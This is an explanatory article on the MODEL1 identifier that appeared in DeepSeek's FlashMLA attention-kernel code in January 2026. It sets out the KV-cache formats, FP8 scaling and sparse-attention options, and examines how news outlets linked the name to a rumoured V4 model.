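# The "MODEL1" identifier in DeepSeek's GitHub code, January 2026

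## What is FlashMLA, and why would its code name a model?

In January 2026, developers noticed an unfamiliar name, MODEL1, in the GitHub code for FlashMLA, an open-source library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The library contains GPU programs for attention, the operation through which a language model uses earlier text to produce more. MODEL1 appeared beside V32, the code's identifier for the company's current model, DeepSeek-V3.2, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026). DeepSeek had not announced a model called MODEL1.

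### DeepSeek's models up to V3.2

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, recalls that V3 drew little notice at first. R1 made the company famous. It has the same architecture as V3, with the same layers, dimensions and form of attention.

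DeepSeek's next releases were an improved R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek unveils new model with sparse attention, slashes API costs* (2025). Both kept V3's architecture, so the same attention code could serve all of these models.

That changed at the end of September with V3.2-Exp, an experimental model. DeepSeek built it on V3.1-Terminus, a revision of V3.1, and added sparse attention, in which the model uses only a selected part of the earlier text when processing each token. DeepSeek's download page for the model called it an "intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture". DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.2 on 1 December as the official successor to V3.2-Exp, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives the two models exactly the same architecture. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, introduced V3.2 that day as the new flagship,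 with 685 billion parameters and weights that anyone could download. When MODEL1 appeared, the flagship was about seven weeks old and DeepSeek had not yet released the next-generation architecture.

### The KV cache and how DeepSeek shrinks it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first runs the whole prompt through its layers, a stage called prefill. It then generates tokens one at a time, a stage called decoding. At each decoding step, the model passes the newest token through its layers (V3 has 61) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The serving software picks one and feeds it back in.

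Attention takes place in every layer. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are vectors (lists of numbers). It multiplies the new token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In V3, 128 heads in each layer do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The length of a head's query and key vectors is its head dimension.

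The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the serving software stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the work for each new token then grows only in proportion to the length of the text so far, but that the GPU has to reread the cache for every token it generates. It does little arithmetic per byte, so memory speed becomes the bottleneck. The GPU must also read the model's weights at each step. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) derives the context length at which cache traffic overtakes weight traffic for three recent GPUs. Each request also needs its own cache, so fewer requests fit on a GPU when the texts are long.

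In standard attention, each token adds 2 × heads × head dimension × layers numbers to the cache, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). With V3's 128 heads of 128 numbers each, standard attention would add 32,768 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, each token would take about 4 megabytes, and a text of 128,000 tokens would take about 500 gigabytes.

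DeepSeek avoids this with Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which it introduced in V2, the predecessor of V3. At each layer, MLA multiplies the vector h that represents a token by a learned matrix D to get a much shorter vector, c = D h, with 512 numbers in V3. Head i can recover its own key, Kᵢ c, and value, Vᵢ c, using the learned matrices Kᵢ and Vᵢ. The cache stores only c, which all 128 heads share.

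During decoding, the GPU can even skip recovering the keys. Head i's score for a stored vector c is qᵢ · (Kᵢ c), where qᵢ is the head's query, and this equals (Kᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c. The GPU therefore multiplies the query by Kᵢᵀ once and compares the result directly with every stored c. Similarly, it averages the stored vectors first and then applies Vᵢ once.

V3 marks a token's position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of a vector by angles that depend on that position. A rotation between Kᵢ and c would differ for every cached token, so the shortcut would fail. MLA therefore carries position in a separate vector of 64 numbers, which all heads also share. These 64 numbers are the RoPE part of the cache entry, and the 512 numbers of c are the NoPE part ("no position embedding"). Together they give the keys a head dimension of 576 during decoding, while the averaged values have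 512.

So V3 caches 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768, or about one fifty-seventh as many. Zhao and colleagues put V3's cache at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Those two models save memory by sharing keys and values across groups of heads.

### What V3.2 added: FP8 storage and sparse attention

According to DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025), one request of 128K tokens needs a cache of 8.72 GiB, at 70 kilobytes per token, and caches of this size can exhaust a GPU's memory or leave the GPU underused because it can serve too few requests at once. That figure assumes BF16, which uses two bytes per number. For V3.2, DeepSeek moved most of the cache to FP8, which uses one byte.

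A single byte allows only 256 patterns, so FP8 is coarse and its range is narrow. The variant that DeepSeek uses cannot go above 448. A scale factor, which is a multiplier stored with a group of numbers, compensates for these limits. Suppose the largest number in a group is 8.96. Dividing it by a scale factor of 0.02 gives 448, which just fits. A neighbor of 3.3 becomes 165, which FP8 has to round to 160, and multiplying by 0.02 gives 3.2. The loss is small here, but one extreme number in a large group would push many ordinary ones toward zero. The V3 report describes using small groups in training for this reason, and V3.2's cache likewise has one scale factor for every 128 numbers.

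DeepSeek left the RoPE part in BF16 because it is sensitive to lost precision. One token's cache entry in one layer of V3.2 therefore looks like this:

| Position in the entry | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1–512 | NoPE part: 512 numbers | FP8 |
| Bytes 513–528 | 4 scale factors | 32-bit floating point |
| Bytes 529–656 | RoPE part: 64 numbers | BF16 |

In BF16 throughout, the entry would take 1,152 bytes. At 656 bytes, the 8.72 GiB request comes down to just under 5 GiB.

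Sparse attention cuts the reading. V3.2 has a small extra component, the lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The indexer has a few heads j of its own, with short queries q and one short key k per earlier token. ReLU replaces negative products with zero, and w is the weight of each indexer head. Full attention then runs only on the top-k entries, the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is one in 64 at 128K tokens. For a text of length L, the computation for the main attention falls from order L² to order L × 2,048. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, but each comparison takes much less computation. The cache stays the same length because a token the indexer leaves out now may rank in the top 2,048 later.

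DeepSeek trained an existing model to work this way. According to the V3.2 report, it first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to match the distribution of the model's ordinary attention. It then turned on selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. In DeepSeek's comparison, V3.2-Exp's benchmark scores were close to those of V3.1-Terminus. Both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while V3.2-Exp scored 19.8 on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, down from 21.7 for V3.1-Terminus.

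### FlashMLA and its kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, and FlashMLA is a collection of kernels for the attention just described. A software directory dates its publication to February 2025. The Standard reported that it was the first release of DeepSeek's "Open Source Week", in which the company promised five code repositories. The report described FlashMLA at that point as a decoding kernel for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs that DeepSeek was already running in production.

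The library then grew along with the models. The introductory page of DeepSeek's *FlashMLA*, as it stood before January 2026, lists a faster decoding kernel in April 2025 and kernels from Nvidia for its newer Blackwell GPUs in August. The kernels for sparse attention followed on 29 September, with V3.2-Exp, and included one that decodes from the FP8 cache. In the code, Hopper is SM90 and Blackwell is SM100. Sparse decoding ran on both, while "dense" decoding, which reads every entry, ran only on Hopper and from a BF16 cache.

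Kernels are written for particular models mostly because their speed comes from an exact fit between the model's dimensions and the chip. DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025) shows how tight that fit is. Each processing unit of a Hopper GPU has 65,536 registers, its fastest storage. The results for 64 heads, at 512 numbers each, fill 32,768 of them. The kernel also needs registers for other things, so a second block of results cannot fit, and DeepSeek could not use a known technique that alternates between two blocks. Its engineers instead split the single block into halves of 64 × 256 and had two groups of threads alternate between those. They also cut each 64 × 576 block of keys into nine square pieces, so the arithmetic could start when the first piece arrived.

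The FP8 kernel depends on even more details of the model. DeepSeek's H800 GPUs, a Hopper variant, cannot convert FP8 to BF16 directly, so the conversion takes about 50 clock cycles per cached token, while the attention arithmetic for 64 heads takes only about 34. DeepSeek's solution relies on V3.2 having 128 heads that all read the same cached entries. Two processing units take 64 heads each, convert half of the data each, and exchange the results. Throughput rose from 250 to 410 trillion operations per second. If the model had a different number of heads or grouped the scale factors differently, the engineers would have to redo this calculation, and perhaps the design.

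The byte layout is just as rigid. Nothing inside a cache entry marks where the scale factors begin, so the kernel reads them from byte 513 onward, and any program that fills the cache has to follow the same order. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, repeats the 656-byte layout almost word for word in its documentation. Some mismatches produce an immediate error. For example, the developer ggaaooppeenngg (2026) shows in *FlashMLA 深度解析* that the sparse decoding kernel rejects a cache in BF16. Other mismatches produce no error. In November 2025 DeepSeek found that its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp had arranged the position data in the indexer in the wrong order. The code ran, but the mistake may have made the model's answers worse.

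Publishing a kernel for a model therefore reveals a good deal about the model's attention. The September code and its documentation alone showed V3.2's head dimension, the split between its NoPE and RoPE parts, its number formats and its use of sparse attention. This disclosed nothing extra at the time, because DeepSeek released the model and a paper alongside the code.

Code for a model can also come out before the model does. Raschka thinks DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp largely to get serving software ready for V3.2, whose sparse attention needed custom code. He infers this from the order of events, and DeepSeek gave no such reason, but a model with a new cache format runs well on other people's servers only after someone has written kernels for it. Once a library handles two formats, its code needs a label for each so that the right kernel reads the right cache. In January 2026, FlashMLA's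 labels were V32 and MODEL1.

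## What did the January code say about MODEL1?

In FlashMLA's code, MODEL1 is a second model type alongside V32, with its own cache format. Its keys have 512 numbers, compared with 576 for V32, and its cache entries take 584 bytes, compared with 656. DeepSeek also added three options for sparse attention: a second cache, a top-k that can vary in length, and an attention sink. It probably wrote them for MODEL1, but V32 can use them too.

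### The commits and the 28 mentions

The first GitHub commit (a recorded set of changes to a repository) to name MODEL1 was made no later than 21 January 2026, because TechNode reported on the name that day. GMT8 Press' *DeepSeek's new model MODEL1 exposed* (2026), a news flash from the same day, linked the update to the first anniversary of R1's release.

A follow-up commit, 48c6dc4, edited flash_mla_interface.py, the Python file through which other programs call the library. PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update* presents this commit as the one that introduced MODEL1, but also says that it removed the phrase "MODEL1-specific" from the decoding function and deleted some comments about head dimensions. The function kept its parameters for a second cache. An earlier commit must have added the phrase for this one to remove it.

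PaperAgent gives no date for 48c6dc4, which probably came before 18 February 2026, because a copy of the interface file stored that day in Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* no longer mentions MODEL1. The copy's comments are intact and describe a single cache format, the 656-byte one, for "DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1, and DeepSeek V3.2". A copy from March has the same text.

The comments in flash_mla_interface.py probably once described MODEL1's format too. In a copy on Hugging Face, DeepSeek's test file quant.py, which packs and unpacks cache entries in both formats, refers readers to those comments for the layout. They now describe only the V32 format. DeepSeek may have been tidying up, since "MODEL1-specific" was a misleading label for options that also work with V32, but that would not explain why MODEL1's format, which the library still supports, has no description.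 If DeepSeek wanted to hide the name, it did so only partly, because the C++ code and the tests still contain it.

The description of that C++ code below is based on a third party's copy, not DeepSeek's own repository. A user stored the copy in March 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. At least one line differs from what DeepSeek would have written, because the test code loads its kernels from a Hugging Face user's temporary package. DeepSeek may also have changed the code between January and March. But the copy agrees on the main points with what PaperAgent found in the follow-up commit, including the head dimension of 512 and the second cache.

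Several reports gave a count of how often the name appeared. GMT8 Press wrote that the update contained "28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files", while *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) placed the 114 files "within the repository". Since 28 mentions can occupy at most 28 files, 114 cannot be the number of files that contain the name. It is more likely the number of files the update changed, which GitHub displays on a commit's page. The 28 mentions probably came from someone searching those changes for "MODEL1".

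The copy makes the figure of 28 plausible. Excluding comments, it contains the name 14 times across four files, after the follow-up had removed some mentions. Eight are in sparse_decode.h, the C++ file that manages sparse decoding, four are in quant.py, and two other files have one each. Most of these mentions repeat the same label where the code has to distinguish two cache formats, so the count is a poor measure of how much the code disclosed.

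### How the code chooses a model type

The list of model types in Hugging Face's `flash-mla/csrc/params.h` has two entries, V32 and MODEL1. Only the data structure for sparse decoding has a field for the model type, unlike those for dense decoding and prefill.

Serving software calls a function in sparse_decode.h with the queries, the cache and a list of the cache entries that each token should read. It never passes the library a model name. The function determines the type from the length of the query vectors, known as the head dimension. A head dimension of 576 means V32, 512 means MODEL1, and any other length produces an error.

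Before that, the function makes several checks. All query heads must share one set of cached vectors, as they do in MLA during decoding. The averaged values must have 512 numbers for either type. The function also computes how many bytes an entry of the given type should take and checks the cache against that size, so it rejects a V32 cache passed with MODEL1 queries. It cannot detect an entry that is the right size but has its contents in the wrong order.

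Once the function has a type, it lists what the call requires, such as 128 heads, the MODEL1 cache format or an attention sink. Each kernel has a matching list of what it supports. The function chooses a kernel based on the GPU, the number of heads and the head dimension, and runs it.

The label MODEL1 describes the shape of a model's attention. V3, V3.1 and V3.2 all have a head dimension of 576, and the code would treat any of them as V32 in sparse decoding. Two models of different sizes could likewise both run as MODEL1 if they shared its head dimension and cache format.

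In *What DeepSeek's Secret "Model1" Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*, Data Party THU used Google's Gemini to analyze the commits and found the same choice between 576 and 512 in another file, common.h. The article wrongly divides V32's 576 into 128 for position (RoPE) and 448 for everything else. The correct split is 64 and 512. The 448 belongs to MODEL1, and 128 is the size of the RoPE part in bytes.

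### From 656 bytes to 584

The calculation of the entry size appears in sparse_decode.h as two sums:

V32: 512 + 64 × 2 + (512 / 128) × 4 = 656

MODEL1: 448 + 64 × 2 + (448 / 64) × 1 + 1 = 584

The terms are, in order, the NoPE part, the RoPE part and the scale factors (the number of groups times the bytes per scale factor). MODEL1 has one extra byte, which the code leaves unused.

| Part of the entry | V32 | MODEL1 |
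|---|---|---|
| NoPE part | 512 numbers, 512 bytes | 448 numbers, 448 bytes |
| RoPE part | 64 numbers, 128 bytes | 64 numbers, 128 bytes |
| Scale factors | 4 of 4 bytes each, 16 bytes | 7 of 1 byte each, 7 bytes |
| Unused | none | 1 byte |
| Total | 656 bytes | 584 bytes |

MODEL1's entry is 72 bytes (11%) smaller. The shorter NoPE part accounts for 64 of those bytes, and the scale factors and the unused byte together account for the other 8. Both formats use almost the same amount of memory per number stored, about 1.14 bytes, so nearly all of the saving comes from MODEL1's shorter vectors.

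An 11% saving is modest compared with what DeepSeek had already achieved with MLA and FP8. If a model had V3.2's 61 layers and stored one entry per token in each, a 128K-token request would need 4.35 GiB in MODEL1's format and 4.88 GiB in V32's. The real saving could be very different, because FlashMLA's code does not include MODEL1's layer count or show how many entries the model stores for a text of a given length.

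MODEL1 has one scale factor for every 64 numbers, compared with one for every 128 in V32. With smaller groups, an extreme number makes fewer of the others less accurate. DeepSeek could not have kept the old groups unchanged anyway, because 448 is not divisible by 128.

MODEL1 stores each of its seven scale factors in a single byte. In V32's 32-bit format, they would take 28 bytes. The byte holds only an exponent, so every scale factor has to be a power of two. In Hugging Face's copy of quant.py, the test code calculates each scale factor by dividing the largest absolute value in the group by 448, the upper limit of this FP8 format, and rounding the result up to the next power of two.

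In the earlier group whose largest number is 8.96, the scale factor of 0.02 now has to become 1/32, or 0.03125. Dividing 8.96 by that gives 286.72, which FP8 rounds to 288, and multiplying back gives 9.0. A neighbor of 3.3 becomes 105.6, rounds to 104, and comes back as 3.25. These errors are about as large as those with an exact scale factor, because FP8's steps shrink along with the numbers. The smallest numbers in the group lose precision because they end up closer to zero, where FP8's steps stop getting smaller.

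The scale factors in V32's test data are also rounded to powers of two, but V32's format can store any 32-bit scale factor, while MODEL1's can store only powers of two.

Power-of-two scaling may also be faster. Multiplying an FP8 number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the result normally fits into BF16 without rounding. The test code restores MODEL1's numbers directly in BF16, whereas it restores V32's in 32-bit arithmetic first. On Hopper GPUs, converting V3.2's cache from FP8 took longer than the attention arithmetic, so a faster conversion would help if the GPU kernels work the same way as the test code.

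### Why one analysis gave 576 bytes

PaperAgent put MODEL1's entry at 576 bytes, against 656 for V3.2. The 576 bytes cover the NoPE part (448) and the RoPE part (128) but leave out the seven scale factors and the unused byte. The V3.2 figure includes its scale factors, so the comparison gives a saving of 12%, which is slightly too high.

The order of the data in memory makes this an easy mistake. A KV cache is divided into blocks, which hold 64 tokens each by default in DeepSeek's tests. In a V32 block, each token's entry contains its own scale factors. A MODEL1 block begins with the NoPE and RoPE parts of all its tokens, in one 576-byte piece per token. All the scale factors follow, at eight bytes per token including the unused one. In a block of 64 tokens, the first token's scale factors begin 36,864 bytes into the block, far from the numbers they apply to.

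DeepSeek's test code uses the same shortened figure. To estimate how much memory a kernel reads, a copy of lib.py on Hugging Face counts 656 bytes per entry for V32 and 576 for MODEL1.

Alignment is a likely reason for moving the scale factors to the end. Nvidia's GPUs copy data in bulk from addresses that are multiples of 16 bytes. Consecutive 576-byte pieces all start at such addresses because 576 is a multiple of 16. With 584-byte pieces, every second one would be misaligned. The test code also pads each block to a multiple of 576 bytes. This adds 64 bytes to a block of 64 tokens, so each entry takes up 585 bytes in practice.

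In this code, 576 is both the head dimension for V32 (the count of numbers in a key) and an unrelated count of bytes for MODEL1.

### Values that include the RoPE part

FlashMLA uses each cached vector as both a key and a value. Hugging Face's copy of ref.py, a slow but simple version of the calculation against which DeepSeek tests its kernels, takes the value from the first 512 numbers of the vector in every case:

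output = Σₛ wₛ · kₛ[1…512]

Here kₛ is the cached vector of token s and wₛ is its weight.

In V32, the values are the first 512 numbers of each vector, which are exactly the NoPE part. V32 therefore uses position to set each token's weight but leaves it out of the values it averages. A MODEL1 vector has only 512 numbers, and the last 64 are the RoPE part. Its values take up the whole vector, so they include position.

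This follows from one line of code and two vector lengths, and it changes how the attention works. If a word appears at positions 10 and 10,000 with otherwise identical vectors, both occurrences contribute the same value in V32. In MODEL1, RoPE rotates 64 of the 512 numbers according to position, so the two values differ, and the difference passes into the output. The rest of the model must either use that information or undo the rotation afterwards. Either would happen outside FlashMLA, so the library does not show which.

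The shorter key also slightly reduces the arithmetic. By the formula in DeepSeek's test code, the work per cached entry and head is proportional to the sum of the key and value head dimensions. This sum is 576 + 512 = 1,088 for V32 and 512 + 512 = 1,024 for MODEL1, a reduction of 6%.

### The second cache, variable top-k and attention sink

Before the MODEL1 update, a program calling the decoding function could give it one cache and one list of entries to read. A README from before the update, in ggaaooppeenngg's repository, shows this older call. The interface file stored on Hugging Face in March has three additions, all of which work only with sparse attention.

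The first is an extra cache, extra_k_cache, with its own list of entries to read. According to the file, the model "will attend to these extra tokens in addition to" those in the main cache. Entries in both caches must have the same format, but the caches can differ in the number of blocks, tokens per block, and entries read per token.

PaperAgent called this a "two-stage cache", but the reference calculation has no stages. It collects the chosen entries from cache A and cache B, joins them into one list and computes a single set of weights. If xₛ is the score of entry s, its weight is:

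wₛ = exp(xₛ) / (Σ_A exp(x) + Σ_B exp(x))

If a token reads 1,000 entries from A and 100 from B, all 1,100 weights add up to one, so B gets only a small share of the total if nothing in it is relevant. Running attention separately on each cache and adding the results would give each cache a total weight of one, however irrelevant its contents. The code does not show what a model would keep in the second cache.

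The second addition is a variable top-k length. The list of entries has a fixed width for all requests in a batch, so a request that needs fewer entries leaves some places empty. Previously the caller marked the empty places with −1, and the kernel spent time on them before disregarding them. With topk_length, the caller can specify how many places to process. The kernels go through the list in groups of 64, so a list of 2,048 places takes 32 groups, while a request with 300 valid entries needs five. During decoding, each request can have its own length, and the second cache has a separate one. During prefill, each token can have its own length.

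The third is the attention sink, a learned number for each head. Without one, a head has to spread its full weight over the entries it reads even when none of them is useful. The sink gives it a way out. With a as the head's sink and Z as the sum of exp(xₛ) over all the entries it reads, FlashMLA multiplies the head's output by

Z / (Z + exp(a))

The interface file writes this as exp(lse) / (exp(lse) + exp(attn_sink)), where lse is the logarithm of Z. Each ordinary weight is exp(xₛ) / Z, so Z cancels and the weights become

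wₛ = exp(xₛ) / (Z + exp(a))

The effect is the same as adding one more entry to the list, with a score of a and a value of zero. If a is 0, exp(a) is 1, so the output keeps 90% of its size when the matches are good and Z is 9, but only 20% when they are poor and Z is 0.25. A sink of minus infinity has no effect, and a sink of plus infinity reduces the output to zero.

The prefill function also accepts a sink and a variable length, but it has no parameter for a second cache.

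### Which features belong to MODEL1 alone

Both model types can use all three additions. In sparse_decode.h, every kernel wrapper that supports V32 also lists the second cache, the variable length and the sink as supported features. DeepSeek's test settings for decoding combine a head dimension of 576 with a sink by default. vLLM's *flashmla sparse* also describes code that uses FlashMLA's kernels to apply the sink for a different model, HY V4.

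There is still good reason to connect the additions with MODEL1. V3.2 did not need them, because it had been running since September 2025 on kernels called through the older interface. The signature of the decoding function also contained the phrase "MODEL1-specific", which DeepSeek later deleted. DeepSeek apparently wrote at least the second cache for MODEL1 and found it simplest to give the shared kernels the same options for both types. The code alone does not show whether MODEL1 used all of these options, because a caller can omit any of them.

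Only MODEL1 has the head dimension of 512, the 584-byte format with one-byte scale factors, and values that include the RoPE part. V32 also has sparse attention and FP8, and the interface file requires an FP8 cache whenever sparse decoding is on. TechNode reported that developers had noted differences in "sparse processing" and "FP8 decoding support". The differences are in how the two types arrange and scale the FP8 numbers, and in the kernels that read them.

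PaperAgent also reported that the follow-up had fixed the head dimension at "512 × 512" and dropped support for other sizes, such as 128 and 192. For sparse decoding, the code requires a head dimension of 512 for values but accepts either 512 or 576 for keys. The sizes 128 and 192 come from separate kernels for dense prefill, which the February copy of the interface still includes.

### Hopper and Blackwell

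MODEL1 runs on both generations of Nvidia GPU that FlashMLA supports. On Hopper, one family of kernels handles both model types, with either 64 or 128 query heads. The library compiles a separate version for each combination of model type and head count, so the sizes are fixed before the program runs.

On Blackwell, the two types use the same kernel for 64 heads but different kernels for 128. For V32, the code calls the 64-head kernel twice, for heads 1 to 64 and then for heads 65 to 128, and each call has to go through the same cache entries. For MODEL1, it calls a separate kernel that handles all 128 heads together and divides the work among pairs of the GPU's processing units. This kernel is the only one in sparse_decode.h that supports MODEL1 but not V32. Its name includes "small_topk", which suggests that DeepSeek designed it for short lists of entries, but sparse_decode.h sets no limit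 on their length.

We can't tell how many heads MODEL1 has from the code's support for both 64 and 128. Serving software often splits a model's heads across several GPUs, so a model with 128 heads may also need the 64-head kernel.

Data Party THU listed "full support" for Blackwell among the signs of a new model, and cited a speed of about 350 trillion operations per second on a B200, one of the Blackwell GPUs. That figure predates MODEL1's appearance in the code. DeepSeek gives it for the existing sparse decoding kernel in the earlier README in ggaaooppeenngg's repository, and adds that the kernel "is not really optimized yet". The dedicated 128-head kernel is better evidence of work on Blackwell for MODEL1, since on that hardware the code still ran V32, the type of DeepSeek's current flagship, in two passes.

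## How was the discovery reported, and what did DeepSeek say?

News sites reported the name MODEL1 on 21 January 2026, twelve days after a report that DeepSeek was about to release a model called V4. Most articles connected the two. They differed in how firmly they called MODEL1 a new architecture, and some made a discovery by outside developers sound like an announcement by DeepSeek. None quoted DeepSeek on what the name meant.

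### The V4 report of 9 January

The Information, an American technology news site, reported on 9 January that DeepSeek would launch V4, the successor to V3, "in the coming weeks". It cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan. They also said that V4 had outperformed existing models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, at coding. DeepSeek's employees had run these early tests on the company's internal benchmarks.

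Other outlets relayed the story within a day, with more specific dates. Sharma's two-sentence Reuters report, *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (2026), gave only the month. *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026), a longer Reuters text that the Chinese broadcaster CGTN published on 10 January, gave mid-February and added that V4 had made breakthroughs in handling extremely long coding prompts. Both versions noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

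The fullest account came from DigitalToday, a Korean outlet. Citing The Information, it reported that DeepSeek planned a release around the Lunar New Year on 17 February, but that the schedule could change. It also relayed a claim that V4 had become better at finding patterns in data throughout its training, without a loss of performance. It described V4 as a next-generation flagship, not a small upgrade based on V3.

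All of this came from one article with two anonymous sources, but that was hard to tell from the coverage on 21 January. TechNode referred to "earlier reporting", while GMT8 Press and Gülen, who writes for the technology site Dataconomy, referred to "reports". None of the three named The Information or repeated the warning about the schedule.

The coding claim also changed. The Information's sources said that V4 had outperformed its rivals in DeepSeek's tests, and Reuters softened this to "could outperform". Gülen kept the softer verb but added that the advantage applied "particularly with long code prompts". Reuters had mentioned long prompts separately, as something V4 could process, and had not compared V4 with other companies' models on them.

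### Who found the name

TechNode credited the find to "developers" without naming any. Gülen cited LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run language models on their own computers. GMT8 Press gave no source.

These three reports probably all drew, directly or indirectly, on one earlier summary rather than on three independent readings of the code. Each lists the same differences between MODEL1 and V32 in the same order: the layout of the KV cache, the handling of sparsity, and FP8 decoding. GMT8 Press and Gülen also give the same counts, 28 mentions and 114 files, and both connect the update with the first anniversary of R1. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence that MODEL1 was a new architecture.

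Gülen's details from LocalLLaMA have a similar problem. According to his article, Reddit users noted that MODEL1 ran on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, returned to a "unified 512-standard dimension", and included a feature called "Value Vector Position Awareness". They also saw possible signs of Engram, a memory system that DeepSeek had recently described in a paper. Data Party THU's Gemini-based analysis gives nearly the same list, including the unusual phrase about value vectors, so either one borrowed from the other or both used a common source. Data Party THU's article has no date, so it is unclear which came first, but some of what Gülen attributed to Reddit users may have come from a chatbot's analysis of the code.

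The phrase probably refers to something real, since MODEL1's values include the RoPE part, unlike V32's. Data Party THU also said the feature was meant to stop information about position from fading in long texts. FlashMLA's code shows the calculation but not DeepSeek's reason for choosing it.

FlashMLA had contained kernels for Blackwell since August 2025, but Gülen also called Blackwell "forthcoming", which made support for it look like a sign of a future product.

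The day of the discovery is less certain than the day of the coverage. AI CERTs' *DeepSeek’s Silent MODEL1 Reveal Sparks Industry Debate* puts the discovery on 20 January and the code changes between 20 and 21 January. That fits the dated reports, but the article is a weak source because it promotes a professional certification and carries a disclaimer that some of the content may be AI-generated. It also gives the number of mentions as "28 to 31" without explaining the range.

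### From "likely" to "reveals"

AI-Radar's undated *DeepSeek working on a new model?* is the most cautious account. It reported only that someone had spotted the name in flash_mla_interface.py, and that it was not yet known whether MODEL1 was an evolution of existing models or a completely new project. But it called the model "tentatively named", as if MODEL1 were a possible product name and not just a label in the code.

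The table compares this wording with that of the other reports.

| Report | Date | Basis it gives | Wording about MODEL1 | Connection to V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Radar | Undated | The interface file | "a new model", nature unclear | None |
| GMT8 Press | 21 January | The code update | "likely a new architecture" | Mentions a flagship expected in mid-February |
| TechNode | 21 January | Developers | "indicating a separate model architecture" | Cites the expected launch of V4 |
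| Gülen | 21 January | Developers and LocalLLaMA | "features a distinct architecture" | Headline places the update "ahead of V4" |
| PaperAgent | Undated | One commit | "a new model named MODEL1" | None |
| Data Party THU | Undated | Gemini's analysis of commits | A new architecture version | Identifies MODEL1 as probably V4 |

The three dated reports appeared on the same day, and the outlets had much the same facts, so the firmer wording was an editorial choice rather than a response to new evidence.

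Sometimes the wording varied within a single article. GMT8 Press used "exposed" in its headline, which fits a discovery by outsiders. Its first sentence described the new model as "unveiled" for R1's anniversary, which sounds like a planned event, and it called the architecture "likely" new only later. Gülen's headline describes DeepSeek as revealing the architecture, the line below it mentions a "GitHub discovery", and the article ends by noting that DeepSeek had not commented.

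"Revealed" is defensible in the narrow sense that DeepSeek published the code itself in a public repository, rather than someone leaking stolen files. But readers normally expect a company that reveals a model to announce it with at least a name and a description. DeepSeek had published support for a model type in a library, and other people had noticed the label.

The update came close to the first anniversary of R1's release on 20 January 2025, which encouraged the view that DeepSeek had revealed the identifier deliberately. Neither GMT8 Press nor Gülen gave evidence that the company had planned the timing, and TechNode did not mention the anniversary. AI CERTs said the press treated the date as deliberate and concluded that the details in the repository "suggest intentional signalling", but an ordinary update that happened to fall in the same week would have looked the same.

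AI CERTs also credited the analysis to different people. TechNode and Gülen reported that developers noticed the differences between MODEL1 and V32, but AI CERTs wrote that "DeepSeek engineers highlighted" them, which makes it seem that the company explained its own code. The first difference AI CERTs lists is a cache format that it says halves memory use. The format saves only 11% over V32, while V32's own earlier move to FP8 saved nearly half.

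The article also cited a speed of 660 trillion operations per second on H800 GPUs as a sign of a major redesign. That figure is for dense decoding, where FlashMLA does not distinguish between MODEL1 and V32.

### How MODEL1 became linked to V4

The Information's article did not give MODEL1 as another name for V4, and the code did not mention V4. The outlets connected the two names, mostly by placing the two stories side by side.

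GMT8 Press made the loosest connection between MODEL1 and DeepSeek's next flagship. It described the code and then added, in its last sentence, that DeepSeek was expected to release the flagship in mid-February. TechNode went further, writing that the references to MODEL1 suggested "preparations for a new flagship model" and that they followed the reporting on V4. A reader would probably conclude that MODEL1 was V4, although TechNode did not say so.

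The line under the headline of Gülen's article claims that the GitHub discovery "suggests a mid-February launch for V4". But the date came from The Information's sources, and nothing in the reports indicates that the code contains a release date. The wording makes the code seem to confirm the date independently.

Data Party THU argued that MODEL1 was likely V4. It reported Gemini's reasoning that the code treated MODEL1 as a branch parallel to V32, not as a patch to it, so MODEL1 had to be a new architecture version. The version after V3.2 would logically be V4. The article ended by asking readers whether they agreed.

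V4 did not arrive by the expected date. On 3 April, The Information still reported that it was likely to arrive "in the next few weeks". The code contained no schedule, so the delay was not evidence for or against MODEL1 being V4.

### How Engram and mHC entered the story

Reports on the discovery also mentioned two techniques that DeepSeek's researchers had recently published papers on. Gülen describes the first, Engram, as a way for a model to look up basic facts instead of recomputing them. The second, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), is a new form of the residual connections that carry information past a model's layers.

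TechNode mentioned both papers and reported that "some developers have speculated" that the upcoming model might use them. Gülen first wrote of "potential implementations" of Engram in the code. Two sentences later he wrote that V4 "is expected to integrate" Engram, without saying who expected this, and linked Engram to retrieval from contexts of more than a million tokens.

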